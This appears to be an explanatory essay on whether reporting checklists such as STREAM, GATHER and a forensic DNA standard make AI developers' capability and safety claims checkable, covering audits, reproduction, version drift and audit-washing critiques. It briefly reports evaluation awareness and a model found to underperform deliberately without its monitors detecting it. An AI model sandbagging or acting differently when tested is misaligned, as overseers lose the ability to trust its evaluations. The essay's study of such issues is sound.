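# Whether reporting checklists can make AI developers' capability and safety claims auditable

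## What reporting checklists and audits are, and five things an auditor can check

Companies that develop advanced AI models usually publish a document with each major release, describing how they tested the model, what it can do and why they think it is safe to release. Regulators, customers and independent researchers read these documents for evidence, and for many of the tests they have no other source. A reporting checklist is a list of facts that such a document must state. Health researchers have used checklists for decades to make published studies easier to judge, and several groups now propose them for AI. People disagree about how much a completed checklist proves, partly because an outsider may want to check several different things, and a checklist helps with some of these far more than others.

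### Model reports and the claims in them

The document goes by several names, including model card, system card and safety card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) call all of them model reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the form in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They asked developers to release each model with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, its test data and its performance for different groups of people, but did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Model reports have since grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages.

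A capability claim is a statement of what a model can or cannot do. For example, in the card for one of its models, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. A safety claim is a statement that a model, with its safeguards, poses no more than a stated level of risk. In the same card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour as low, up from its earlier rating of very low.

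Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, draw a similar distinction between descriptive claims (the model gets a certain score on a test) and normative ones (the model is safe enough). A test score alone is descriptive, but it becomes part of a normative claim when authors use it to argue for a release. This distinction differs slightly from the one between capability and safety. The statement that a model falls below a danger threshold describes a capability, but Vishwarupe and colleagues count it as normative because release decisions depend on it.

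### Checklists and standards

Most items on a reporting checklist are plain facts, such as the number of test questions or the version of the model tested. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting in health research, uses the broader term "reporting guideline". Its *What is a reporting guideline?* defines this as a "checklist, flow diagram, or structured text", developed by an explicit method, that guides authors in reporting one type of research. Authors who complete a checklist write beside each item where the information appears, for example in the second paragraph of the methods. If they omit an item, the network's *What are reporting guidelines?* advises them to explain why.

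A reporting standard adds rules and examples that define what counts as meeting each checklist item. For example, one item in McCaslin and colleagues is whether the report states the number of evaluation items. The rule for that item gives partial credit for the number alone. A developer that used only part of a longer test must also give the length of the original and explain how it chose the questions, because "200 questions" could otherwise mean the whole test or the 200 easiest questions.

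Neither reporting checklists nor standards judge the quality of the research. The EQUATOR Network says reporting guidelines are "not design standards or tools for quality appraisal", and McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report with "highly flawed" tests can meet their standard if it gives reviewers enough detail to find the flaws. Checklists for AI are also new. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST issued a draft for public comment. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI testing as only beginning to emerge.

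### Audits and assurance

In an audit, a party other than the developer tests claims against evidence and reports a finding. For example, an outside firm carries out a small audit when it reruns a sample of a developer's tests and reports how well the results match the published ones. Checking a model report against a list of items is not an audit, because it doesn't test the report's claims against evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of the most capable models also requires deep and secure access to information that the company keeps private.

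Assurance is how much confidence an audit's finding justifies, and it depends heavily on what the auditor saw. After three weeks of sending a model questions and reading its answers, an auditor might report finding no evidence that the model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. After some months with internal documents, samples of test logs and staff interviews, the auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests. Both conclusions come from Brundage and colleagues' examples for the lower two of their four assurance levels. A reader told only that a model "passed an audit" cannot tell which conclusion the auditor reached.

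### Five questions about one claim

An invented example makes the differences concrete. A developer's report on a model, Model M, contains this sentence: "Model M answers 40% of 200 laboratory troubleshooting questions, experts answer 55%, so release needs no extra safeguards." The two percentages are test results. Behind them stands a capability claim, that Model M is worse than experts at sorting out failed experiments, and the last clause is a safety claim. An auditor can ask five things about it:

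1. Does the report state every item that a reader needs?
2. Is what it states true to the developer's records?
3. Does the result recur when someone repeats the test?
4. Is the system that the developer tested the one that it deployed?
5. Does the result support the claim?

The sentence about Model M does badly on the first of these because it omits who the experts were, how many took part and whether they could look things up. It also omits the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that the developer used to draw out the model's best performance. These details can change what the score means. If the developer ran the test with safeguards switched on, some of the 120 questions that Model M failed may be questions it refused, and a user who got around the safeguards would get more help than the score suggests. McCaslin and colleagues list this problem among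 the known faults of model reports. An auditor can find the gap using only the report and a good checklist, without access to the developer.

Suppose the developer now fills in every item. The revised report describes the experts, the prompts and the safeguards, and lists the full length of the test as 200 questions. But the records show that the test had 260 questions, and that staff dropped 60 after seeing Model M's answers, including 48 it had answered correctly. On the whole test, Model M scored 128 out of 260, or 49%. The report is false even though the checklist is complete, and a reader couldn't tell from the report alone.

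Published figures can also be wrong without any intent to mislead. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, on September 22 to correct for a misconfiguration. To catch such errors before the developer does, an outsider needs the logs or an attestation (a signed statement that something is so) from a third party who has seen them. A short audit may not go that far. Brundage and colleagues write that, at the lowest level in their scheme, auditors take what the company tells them largely at face value.

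Reproduction means obtaining a reported result again by following the reported method, and it can fail even when the records confirm every statement in the report. An outside team might put the same 200 questions to the same stored copy of Model M and get 52%. This could happen even though the report was accurate if, as it stated, another language model marked the answers, and the developer of that model has since updated it.

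Some difference between the original score and a repeat is normal, so the team needs to know how large a difference should worry it. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international network of public AI testing bodies, gives the example of a model that gets 83 questions right out of 100. The 95% confidence interval, which the guidance explains as the range of scores to expect from different sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. The same calculation for Model M's 80 out of 200 gives about 33% to 47%. A score of 44% on fresh questions would therefore be unremarkable, but 52% would call for an explanation. If the repeat uses the original 200 questions, the two scores should be closer still, because the choice of questions no longer adds variation. Often, though, outsiders cannot attempt the repeat. McCaslin and colleagues concede that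 even a highly detailed report may not be enough when the test relied on a private version of the model, private questions or private software.

If the repeat does give 40%, the outside team has confirmed the score for the copy in the developer's archive, but customers may be using a different one. Developers save snapshots of a model at various points in training, and they can release one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) in several forms. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so Anthropic notes throughout its card which of the two it evaluated. OpenAI warns that the scores it lists for its earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it reported on at launch.

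The developer of Model M could have tested a snapshot from March, trained it for another month on scientific papers and released the result under the same name. Every statement about the test would still be true. A checklist can record the exact version the developer tested, but an auditor has to examine the live system to learn what now runs on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the two using statistical signatures of a model's behaviour. They also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

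Even if the deployed model is the tested one and does score 40%, the conclusion may not follow. The first weak point is the step from the score to the capability. Developers often present benchmark results as direct measurements, but Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that they are inferences that assume a theory of what it means to be capable at a task. The AAIMES Network distinguishes two ways the inference can fail. A test lacks construct validity if it does not measure what its makers say it measures. For example, written questions about failed experiments may be a poor measure of how much a model helps someone through weeks of laboratory work. A test lacks external validity if its conditions do not reflect the conditions of use, as when the developer gave Model M one attempt per question but real users can ask a hundred times.

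Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a further complication because the model may behave differently once the test is over. OpenAI lists it as a limitation of its own alignment tests. In trials that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI also found that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected by the monitors.

The inference from capability to safety is weaker still in this example. Experts are the right comparison if the worry is that a model might replace experts. If the worry is that it might help a novice, the novice's unaided score matters more, and the report on Model M does not include one. If novices score 15% alone, a model that scores 40% would help them considerably. Anthropic judged that its model fell short of replacing rare experts but still released Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards, because the model could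 already help people with much less training. A developer could report the argument "worse than experts, so no extra safeguards" completely, truthfully and reproducibly, about exactly the system it sells, and the conclusion could still be wrong.

### Four positions

People who see disclosure as the remedy care most about whether the report includes every needed item, because nobody can repeat a test or dispute a conclusion without the details. Critics who think that checklists certify paperwork care most about whether the result supports the claim, which can remain uncertain even when the checklist is complete. Supporters of confidential access for auditors, including Brundage and colleagues, think the decisive check is whether the report matches the developer's records, because a public document cannot establish that. People who want technical proof, such as a signed statement that a computer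 chip produces about the software running on it, care most about whether the developer tested the same system that people are using.

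## The case that detailed reporting makes AI claims checkable

Supporters of disclosure point out that outsiders cannot dispute a test if they don't know how the developer ran it. A reader who knows who wrote the questions for Model M, how staff prompted the model and how they marked its answers can look for mistakes, compare the result with other tests and propose a better test. Researchers who estimate rates of death and disease around the world faced a similar problem in the early 2010s. The checklist they wrote in response shows what full disclosure involves and which parts of it AI companies would struggle to copy.

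### Health estimates that few people could check

Many countries do not record every death or every case of a disease, so international agencies estimate the missing figures with statistical models. For countries with no data at all, they predict the figures from facts such as national income. The published tables often present all these figures the same way. *Global estimates of country health indicators* (AbouZahr, Boerma and Hogan, 2017) gives the example of child mortality. Canada's estimate is based on complete registration of births and deaths and needs little adjustment, while Guinea-Bissau's is based on a small amount of census and survey data combined by a model.

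Governments often distrusted the results. AbouZahr and colleagues describe national officials who hesitated to accept figures that differed from their own and came from methods their technical staff could not explain. The officials had some reason for caution, because a change of method can look like a change in health. In 1998, an internal review noticed an apparent fall in worldwide vaccination coverage. Danovaro-Holliday, Gacic-Dobo and colleagues explain in *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)* (2021) that the figures fell because India, Indonesia and Bangladesh had started to report results from household surveys, which were lower than those from their administrative records.

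In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a working group of statisticians, other researchers and journal editors to write reporting rules for health estimates. *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (Stevens, Alkema and colleagues, 2016) presents the result, a checklist of 18 items called GATHER. Much of it covers input data. For each data source, authors must state the population it covers, how and when it was collected, and the sample size. They must identify any data they left out for ad hoc reasons and supply the rest in a file that others can easily process, such as a spreadsheet.

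On methods, authors must describe every step of the analysis, including the formulas, and explain how they chose between candidate models. They must give a range of uncertainty for their estimates, state which sources of error it leaves out, and discuss any modelling assumptions that affect how to interpret the results. They must also state how others can get the computer code. Stevens and colleagues regard access to code as essential, but they accept key segments as a minimum because researchers often lack the money to document the rest.

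Stevens, Hogan and Boerma noted in *Improving reporting of health estimates* (2016) that, apart from GATHER, none of eight leading guidelines for health studies that involve data analysis required authors to release their data or code. In *Reporting of health estimates prior to GATHER* (2017), Cokljat, Henderson and colleagues examined 212 articles and United Nations reports from 2010 to 2015 and found that the average study reported only 47% of GATHER's items. About 93% gave an overview of their method, but only 38% described the analysis in detail and fewer than 3% explained how to get the code, so readers could almost never redo the work. Cokljat and colleagues left one item unscored, the description of biased data, because judging whether a study had covered it required expertise in more health topics than they had.

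Stevens and colleagues say that complying with GATHER does not make an estimate good. Danovaro-Holliday and colleagues, several of whom worked for WHO or UNICEF, agree. They used the checklist to assess the two agencies' own vaccination estimates, and judged them fully compliant with 17 of the 18 items and partly compliant with the other, which covers the choice between candidate models. But they wrote that compliance is "not an indicator of quality" and means only that readers have the information to judge quality for themselves.

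The checklist answers show that WHO and UNICEF adopt a government's reported figure unless other evidence, such as a household survey, challenges it, and that the government's figure may depend on an outdated census. Knowing this helps a sceptical reader find the weak estimates by looking at countries without recent surveys, though the disclosure does not improve the estimates themselves.

### Applying the same list to an AI claim

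Most of GATHER's requirements have a counterpart in AI testing. For each disclosure, the last column below gives a question that a reader of the report on Model M could then ask.

| Authors of health estimates report | The AI developer would report | A reader could then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Data: each source, how they found it and what they excluded | The test questions, who wrote them, how many the developer dropped, and the exact model version | Did staff drop questions that the model had answered correctly? |
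| Analysis: every step, the choice between models, and the code | Elicitation and grading: prompts, tools, attempts per question, marking rules and software | Would ten attempts per question have raised the score? |
| Assumptions that affect how people should interpret the result | The threat model (who might misuse the AI model, and how) and the score that would count as dangerous | Why compare the model with experts if the worry is novices? |
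| Changes since the last estimate, with reasons | Changes to the test or the elicitation since the previous model | Did the score move because the model changed or because the test did? |

The comparison fails because outsiders cannot access the inputs to the AI results. With the data and code for a health estimate, another researcher can run the calculation and should get the same answer. Nobody can do this for Model M from a document, because only the developer has the model that produces the answers. GATHER exempts data that authors cannot share for ethical or legal reasons, such as third-party ownership, though authors should name whoever holds the rights. This exception might cover a few of the many sources behind a health estimate, but for a proprietary AI model it would cover the one input on which the whole result depends.

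Health data also stay the same after publication. A household survey from 2010 may turn out to be wrong, but publishing an estimate based on it doesn't change the survey. AI developers, by contrast, keep changing their models, so even a complete and accurate report can soon describe a system that no customer uses.

Publishing the questions in an AI test can also spoil it, because later models may learn the answers in training, and a high score would then no longer show how well they handle new problems. The AAIMES Network therefore advises evaluators not to release their test questions in full, and thinks the risk will fall substantially only if they withhold a large share. Some questions are also dangerous to publish because they describe how to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A reporting standard for AI therefore has to give readers useful information without the open data that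 GATHER treats as best practice.

### How STREAM works

STREAM, a checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria in six groups. Three connect the test to a danger by requiring the developer to describe who might misuse the model and how, state what scores would show that the model has or lacks the worrying ability, and print a sample question with an answer. Nine cover the test itself, including the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what marked the answers.

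Another three criteria concern elicitation, including which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get around them. Three more cover the model's scores, a measure of their uncertainty, and how many times the developer ran the test. Five concern the baseline, which is usually the performance of human experts, and include how long the experts had and whether they could search the internet. The last five concern the developer's conclusion. The report must state what results would have changed it, how performance might improve in the coming months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

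Each criterion has a "minimum" and a "full credit" level. For the criterion on what a test can show, the minimum is to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. For full credit, the developer must give the relevant score ranges, justify them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a fictional developer that tests a model's laboratory troubleshooting. Before running the test, the developer decides that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would rule out expert-level ability, and that anything higher would mean more tests were needed.

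This criterion would have required Model M's developer to explain in the report why it used the experts' 55% as the threshold. If it had used the novices' much lower score, the model's result would not have ruled anything out. A developer that must also report when it chose the threshold cannot change it after seeing the result without disclosing that.

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it reaches only the minimum, and otherwise nothing. The half points are meant to recognize developers' honest but incomplete efforts. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for details in the test-maker's original paper unless the report repeats them. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion.

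The criteria are worded narrowly because vague requirements invite vague answers. McCaslin and colleagues considered early on asking whether a report describes how the test was developed, but chose instead to ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two model reports using a near-final draft, and clarified the criteria based on the feedback.

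The score measures only the reporting, so a developer that used one AI model to mark another's answers, and never checked the marking against human experts, can get full credit by admitting this and briefly explaining why. A reader then knows to treat the marks with caution. But McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe, and they acknowledge a problem that better wording cannot fix. STREAM requires some details only where they apply, such as any sign that the human experts were not trying hard. If a developer omits such a sign, a grader will usually be unable to tell that it existed.

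### Why publish, rather than tell a few people

Several AI developers already share details of their tests with government institutes, but publishing those details would let more people review them. Mistakes are likely because companies often test models under severe time pressure and the science of testing is young. A virologist may notice that a question has two right answers, while a statistician may notice that 30 questions are too few to support the conclusion. A government institute with a few weeks before a release may not have both experts available.

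Publication also helps people who will never audit anything. Governments and companies can prepare for a dangerous capability if a developer predicts that its next model will have it. Other developers can copy a good method or avoid a bad one. Publication is most needed for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer usually cannot reverse the release if someone finds an error.

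Detailed reporting takes fairly little effort. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to all their criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. A developer who ran the test carefully should already have most of the facts. Writing them down may also improve the test, as Stevens and colleagues suggest for health estimates, because analysts sometimes find their own errors when they have to document each step.

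McCaslin and colleagues also point to scandals in other industries. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Strict reporting rules might have exposed such an omission, or at least forced the company to lie outright. Their Volkswagen example supports the argument less well, because the company manipulated the emissions tests themselves, and a complete report of a rigged test could have looked sound.

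### Details too dangerous to publish

Developers cannot publish everything a reader might want, because some details, such as a good description of how testers got around a model's safeguards, would help other people do the same. STREAM offers two ways to handle such details, the simpler of which is to black out part of the text. In one sample answer, the fictional developer prints a question about modifying a pathogen but removes the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps. It leaves in the structure of the task, the approximate length of the missing passages and a note that the question is about average in difficulty. A reader can still see that the test requires a detailed plan and not just a fact from a textbook.

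Where redacting details is not enough, the developer can use a third-party attestation. It gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and says so in the model report. The body then makes a statement about what it saw, and the developer loses no points for the omission. McCaslin and colleagues flag several details that are likely to need this, including methods for bypassing safeguards, but developers may use it wherever they reasonably believe that publication would harm the public interest.

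The value of such an attestation depends on its wording. A reviewer who writes "We received the developer's prompts" confirms only that the prompts exist. Readers also need to know whether the prompts were good enough, which a reviewer could address by writing "We examined the prompts and think that they drew out the model's best performance." *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) recommends this more demanding kind of attestation for elicitation, with the independent body publicly confirming that the developer followed best practice. It suggests the same solution when a developer wants secrecy for commercial reasons.

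The AAIMES Network takes a similar approach but separates three audiences. The public gets enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. For a hazardous set of questions, the public version might explain how experts wrote and checked the questions and include a few harmless invented examples. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organizations, get more sensitive information under controls. The developer gets the full findings, including any weaknesses it needs to fix.

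These arrangements are sensible, but accepting them means accepting part of the argument for giving auditors confidential access. A member of the public who reads an attestation relies on the judgment of whoever signed it. The developer also has considerable freedom to decide which details are sensitive. If it withholds most of the details of elicitation and grading on these grounds, readers will be able to check little of the public report without trusting someone else.

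### Three model reports against the standard

Reed and colleagues, all of whom had helped to write STREAM, applied it to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. For most of the tests, two analysts separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons, though the Gemini report had only one analyst in this first round. The full team of three then discussed the disagreements, settled a few by majority vote and invited the companies to object.

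The team found 16 of 23 criteria that at least one report met partly or fully, including eight that at least one report met in full. No report even partly met any of the other seven. STREAM has 28 criteria, and the total here is probably lower because some are alternatives. Three criteria apply only if people mark the answers, and another three only if an AI model does. Three more apply if the developer compared the model with people, and two if it did not. Leaving out one set of marking criteria and the two for reports without a human comparison gives 23. Even fewer criteria apply to multiple-choice tests, which need neither kind of marker.

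The figure of 16 overstates how well any single test was reported, because it takes the best performance on each criterion from anywhere in the three reports. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported test for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and no Gemini test met more than 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues see an opportunity in this unevenness, because each company could improve its report by copying the others. All three used a version of the same virology test. Google was the only one to give a labelled confidence interval for its result, but it left out the human experts' score, which OpenAI and Anthropic both included.

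In its report, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether its ability was worrying. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published papers. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the gap was small enough to be plausibly due to chance. One of the comparisons is uneven, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Still, because Google had reported its results and the experts' scores were already public, Reed and colleagues could produce evidence about risk without access to Google's records.

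The criteria that no report met would be harder to satisfy by copying from a published paper. None of the three companies printed a sample question from its chemical and biological tests, fully described its elicitation, or specified concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic's report, for example, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or plans, so they did not know what a high score meant.

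The other two gaps are at least as serious. Without a detailed account of the elicitation, a reader cannot tell whether poor results reflect the model's limits or too little effort by the testers. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain which combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. Without that explanation, a reader cannot rule out that the company would have reached the same conclusion whatever the tests showed.

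These findings come from three reports about one kind of danger, and the models are several generations old. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people applying the same criteria could disagree with some of their scores. Their overall impression was that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

### Later standards

It is unclear how far developers have adopted STREAM. Several of the people who wrote it work at GovAI, a research organization, and the research summary in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says only that the organization's researchers "proposed" it. Even wide adoption would not show that checklists lead authors to report more, or to report truthfully. Trials in health research and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on openness, provide better evidence on that question.

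Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvalCards* that existing documents fall short on reproducibility, accessibility and accountability, and they offer a preliminary format for concise summaries. The AAIMES Network expects evaluators to make more use of templates, including one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but warns that overly rigid rules may encourage developers to game them.

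Supporters of disclosure agree on the aim but have not settled on one list. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) differs most from STREAM, describing itself as a "permissive reporting standard rather than a prescriptive checklist". It draws on existing information from different places, so a card can combine the results of a particular test run with a general description of the test, including how it was built and how it should be scored. STREAM requires the developer to put everything in one document, which makes the developer responsible for every gap. The permissive design may produce usable records even when the developer does not cooperate.

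### A result that hid an improvement

The virology test in the three reports shows the value and the limits of disclosure. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, created the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI's report on o3 gave a score of 59% for both o3 and an earlier model, o1. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

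OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify all the correct answers. When SecureBio ran the harder version, the newer model, o3, scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. This nine-point improvement did not show up in OpenAI's version.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated, meaning that better models can no longer score higher on it. The ceiling could be as low as 59%. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that scores on several biology tests have levelled off well below 100%, probably in part because the tests contain errors. The format may not explain everything, since OpenAI used an early edition of the test with slightly different questions.

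Readers could notice the problem because OpenAI reported that o3 had taken the single-answer version. STREAM requires this sort of detail at the minimum level of its criterion on format and scoring. For full credit, a developer must also point out and justify any departure from the test makers' recommended method. OpenAI could not have done this for the virology test, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report. OpenAI did clearly explain a similar change to another test, ProtocolQA, which it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

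Once SecureBio's recommendation was public, anyone could compare it with OpenAI's report and see that the 59% came from an easier test. *Evaluation Cards* proposes a format that stores each test's recommended scoring beside the results, which might make such mismatches easier to spot. If OpenAI had given only the test's name and the two scores, readers would have had no reason to question the tie.

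But SecureBio had to run a new test to find that o3 had improved. Spotting the mismatch was not enough, because the two models might also have tied on the harder version, and no further detail about how OpenAI ran the easier one could have ruled that out. SecureBio could run the new test because it had the questions and could query both models. If the test had been private to OpenAI, or the models unreleased, a careful reader could have suspected the problem but would have had to ask OpenAI for the answer.

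## The case that checklists certify paperwork

SecureBio could show that o3 had improved because it could run its own test. Most readers of a model report cannot run one, so they have to decide how much a complete report is worth by itself. Critics of auditing and of transparency think it may be worth little. They argue that an organization can become very good at producing the documents auditors want without becoming better at its work.

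### Becoming auditable

From the 1980s, governments in Britain and elsewhere relied less on controlling public services directly and more on regulators and organizations' own internal checks. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1999) that people came to expect more of audits than audits could deliver. Auditors need something to inspect, so organizations introduced numerical measures of performance to make themselves "auditable", according to a summary of the research by LSE, the London university where Power teaches.

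British universities, for example, already reported on their teaching and research, and were then told to report on the social and economic impact of that research too. A department might respond by asking companies for letters saying its work had helped them. An auditor can count the letters and confirm they are genuine without learning whether the research did much good.

The paperwork in this example does not change the research, but Power also worries that the demand for records can change the work itself. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) describes organizations that reshape themselves to be ready for inspection, and lists the damage critics have documented, including staff who put procedure ahead of purpose. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to replace an informative but untidy test, such as watching novices work in a laboratory for weeks,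 with a multiple-choice test that is easy to describe.

Writers on AI often use "auditability" more favourably than Power does. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines it as the characteristics, processes and design features of a system that make an audit possible. Power argues that an organization can acquire many of these solely for the auditor's benefit.

### Seeing and understanding

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that even a complete and honest record would be enough, a possibility Power's complaint leaves open. In *Seeing without knowing*, they question the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it, and that people who understand it will be able to control it. They list ten ways this can fail.

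People who inspect a disclosure may not understand what they see. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers could not say exactly where the fault lay, although they had full access to the design. Disclosure may also change nothing if the public has no power over the company. And a company can bury an important fact under unimportant ones, deliberately or not. Model reports that run to hundreds of pages carry this risk.

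Ananny and Crawford also object to looking "inside" an algorithm at all. They argue that what it does depends on the people and institutions around it, so investigators should look across the whole system. Even a full description of Model M's test would not cover the staff who decide whether a worrying score delays a release.

This is a strong argument against treating disclosure as sufficient, but readers can often use a disclosed fact without understanding the system. Someone who learns that the developer dropped 60 questions after seeing the answers can reject Model M's score without knowing how the model works. The argument also applies to confidential audits. If Google's own engineers could not explain the fault, an auditor might not have been able to either.

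### Audit-washing

Critics call an audit "audit-washing" when it lends credibility to an inadequate system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) cites studies of a New York City law on bias audits of hiring software. The law gives companies considerable discretion over whether their software is covered, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which companies have complied.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a similar complaint about AI rules. A developer may satisfy a law with documents and its own signed statements even though no independent party can check the underlying claim. They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true, but people tend to give it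 more weight than its evidence warrants.

No single critic sets out the whole case against AI checklists, but their arguments fit together in five steps:

1. The developer writes the evidence about itself.
2. The people who draft the checklist choose items that are easy to document.
3. Regulators, customers or courts reward a high score.
4. The developer moves effort from testing to documents.
5. Readers take the score as evidence about the model.

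### Five DNA audits that could all pass

Some of the best evidence on these steps comes from forensic laboratories. When a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people, many US laboratories use software to compare two explanations, one that includes the suspect's DNA and one that does not. An analyst must first enter several judgments, including how many people contributed to the sample. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits.

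The standard ASB 018, published in 2020, sets out what the tests must cover. Jin and colleagues compared it with the five audit reports they could find in a public repository, all on a program called STRmix. Under the most lenient reading of any ambiguous wording, all five reports complied. They then compared the reports with the standard's evident intent.

| Aim of the standard | What the text asks for | What laboratories reported |
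|---|---|---|
| Limits on which kinds of sample the software may analyse | Nothing explicit: the text mentions "limitations" but doesn't define them or require a laboratory to state any | None used the errors it found to set such a limit |
| A test of the analyst and the software together | An evaluation of what users enter, with no minimum | Two gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst would have to estimate |
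| Results judged against targets set in advance | Studies that "address" accuracy and related measures | Maryland's found that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and called its performance "as expected", without having said what it expected |
| Enough samples to give reliable results | "Sufficient" studies | Maryland's tested the consistency of repeated runs on one sample, while one from New York used eight |

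Giving the software the true number of contributors matters because analysts often misjudge it. In one New York audit that did use their estimates, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, which caused some of the software's errors. The report suggested that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain other errors, but the laboratory had not tested this.

One requirement shows especially clearly how an audit can certify paperwork. Laboratories must evaluate whether their test samples suit the software's intended use. Jin and colleagues checked only whether any part of the report claimed that the laboratory had done this evaluation. On the lenient reading, a laboratory could meet the requirement just by saying it had done the evaluation.

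These findings show what the wording permits, but not that laboratories exploit it. Three of the five reports were older than the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to comply with it. Jin and colleagues estimate that about a hundred such reports exist, so these five may be unusual. An official assessor might also read the requirements more strictly. Two of the researchers regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, so they know it unusually well but are not detached observers.

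ASB 018 also differs from a reporting checklist because it sets requirements for what laboratories do as well as what they write. STREAM's narrower items would have exposed several of the gaps, but a laboratory that reported testing one sample would still satisfy an item on sample size.

### How well the steps hold up

A model report is by definition the developer's own document, so the developer writes the evidence. Companies also write their own accounts, but financial auditors then test those accounts against other records. Self-written evidence is a serious problem only when nobody checks it. The DNA reports suggest that evidence can go unchecked even when a second organization is nominally responsible. Colorado's report opens with a memo saying that the software's developer had supplied the summary and data files.

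Checklists vary in how much they favour items that are easy to report. Seth and Sankarapu argue that the rush to release products, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests push regulators towards evidence that is easy to collect. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, but say they have not proved that these pressures caused the pattern they found. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) draw on decades of work on corporate sustainability reports. They say companies often describe their programmes and practices, when readers are more likely to need to know where the real risks are and who is responsible for them. One works for Partnership on AI, which is promoting its own disclosure recommendations, and the other advises it.

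STREAM is a partial counterexample because developers would find it uncomfortable to answer its questions about what would have changed their conclusion and whether anyone disagreed. But every criterion counts equally, so a developer that wanted a better score quickly would start with the easy items. Only a full score is considered sufficient, though a reader who sees just the total may not know that.

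Courts reward compliance with standards. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court found that a DNA program met the relevant standards and counted this in favour of admitting its results. STREAM is voluntary and has no such legal weight, so the claim that AI developers will be rewarded for compliance is mostly a prediction about what would happen if regulators or large customers began to rely on scores.

The critics' most important claim is that checklists shift effort from testing to documents, because a checklist that didn't do this might be useless but would do little harm. It is also the claim for which they have the least direct evidence about AI. In a 2019 article, Power acknowledged that the original thesis lacked an explicit account of how audits change organizations from within, and proposed that staff who keep producing records for auditors gradually come to treat the reported figures as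 plain facts about performance. This is a theory, and Power's *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) offers it as a guide for future research.

ASB 018 advised DNA laboratories to review their older audits and add to them where necessary, but none uploaded an updated version of a report from before 2020. Jin and colleagues infer that the standard did not change what laboratories were doing. The repository is voluntary, so some may have revised their audits without uploading them. If the inference is right, the problem was that the standard hardly affected these laboratories, not that it diverted their effort into paperwork. Trials in health research measure such effects better because they compare authors who had a checklist with authors who did not.

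The last step combines the logical point that a high score does not establish good work with the claim that readers mistake one for the other. GATHER and STREAM already accept the logical point, but whether readers still make that mistake is less clear. The *Anderson* court gave weight to compliance, but other courts have looked at what the laboratories wrote.

### What a written statement makes possible

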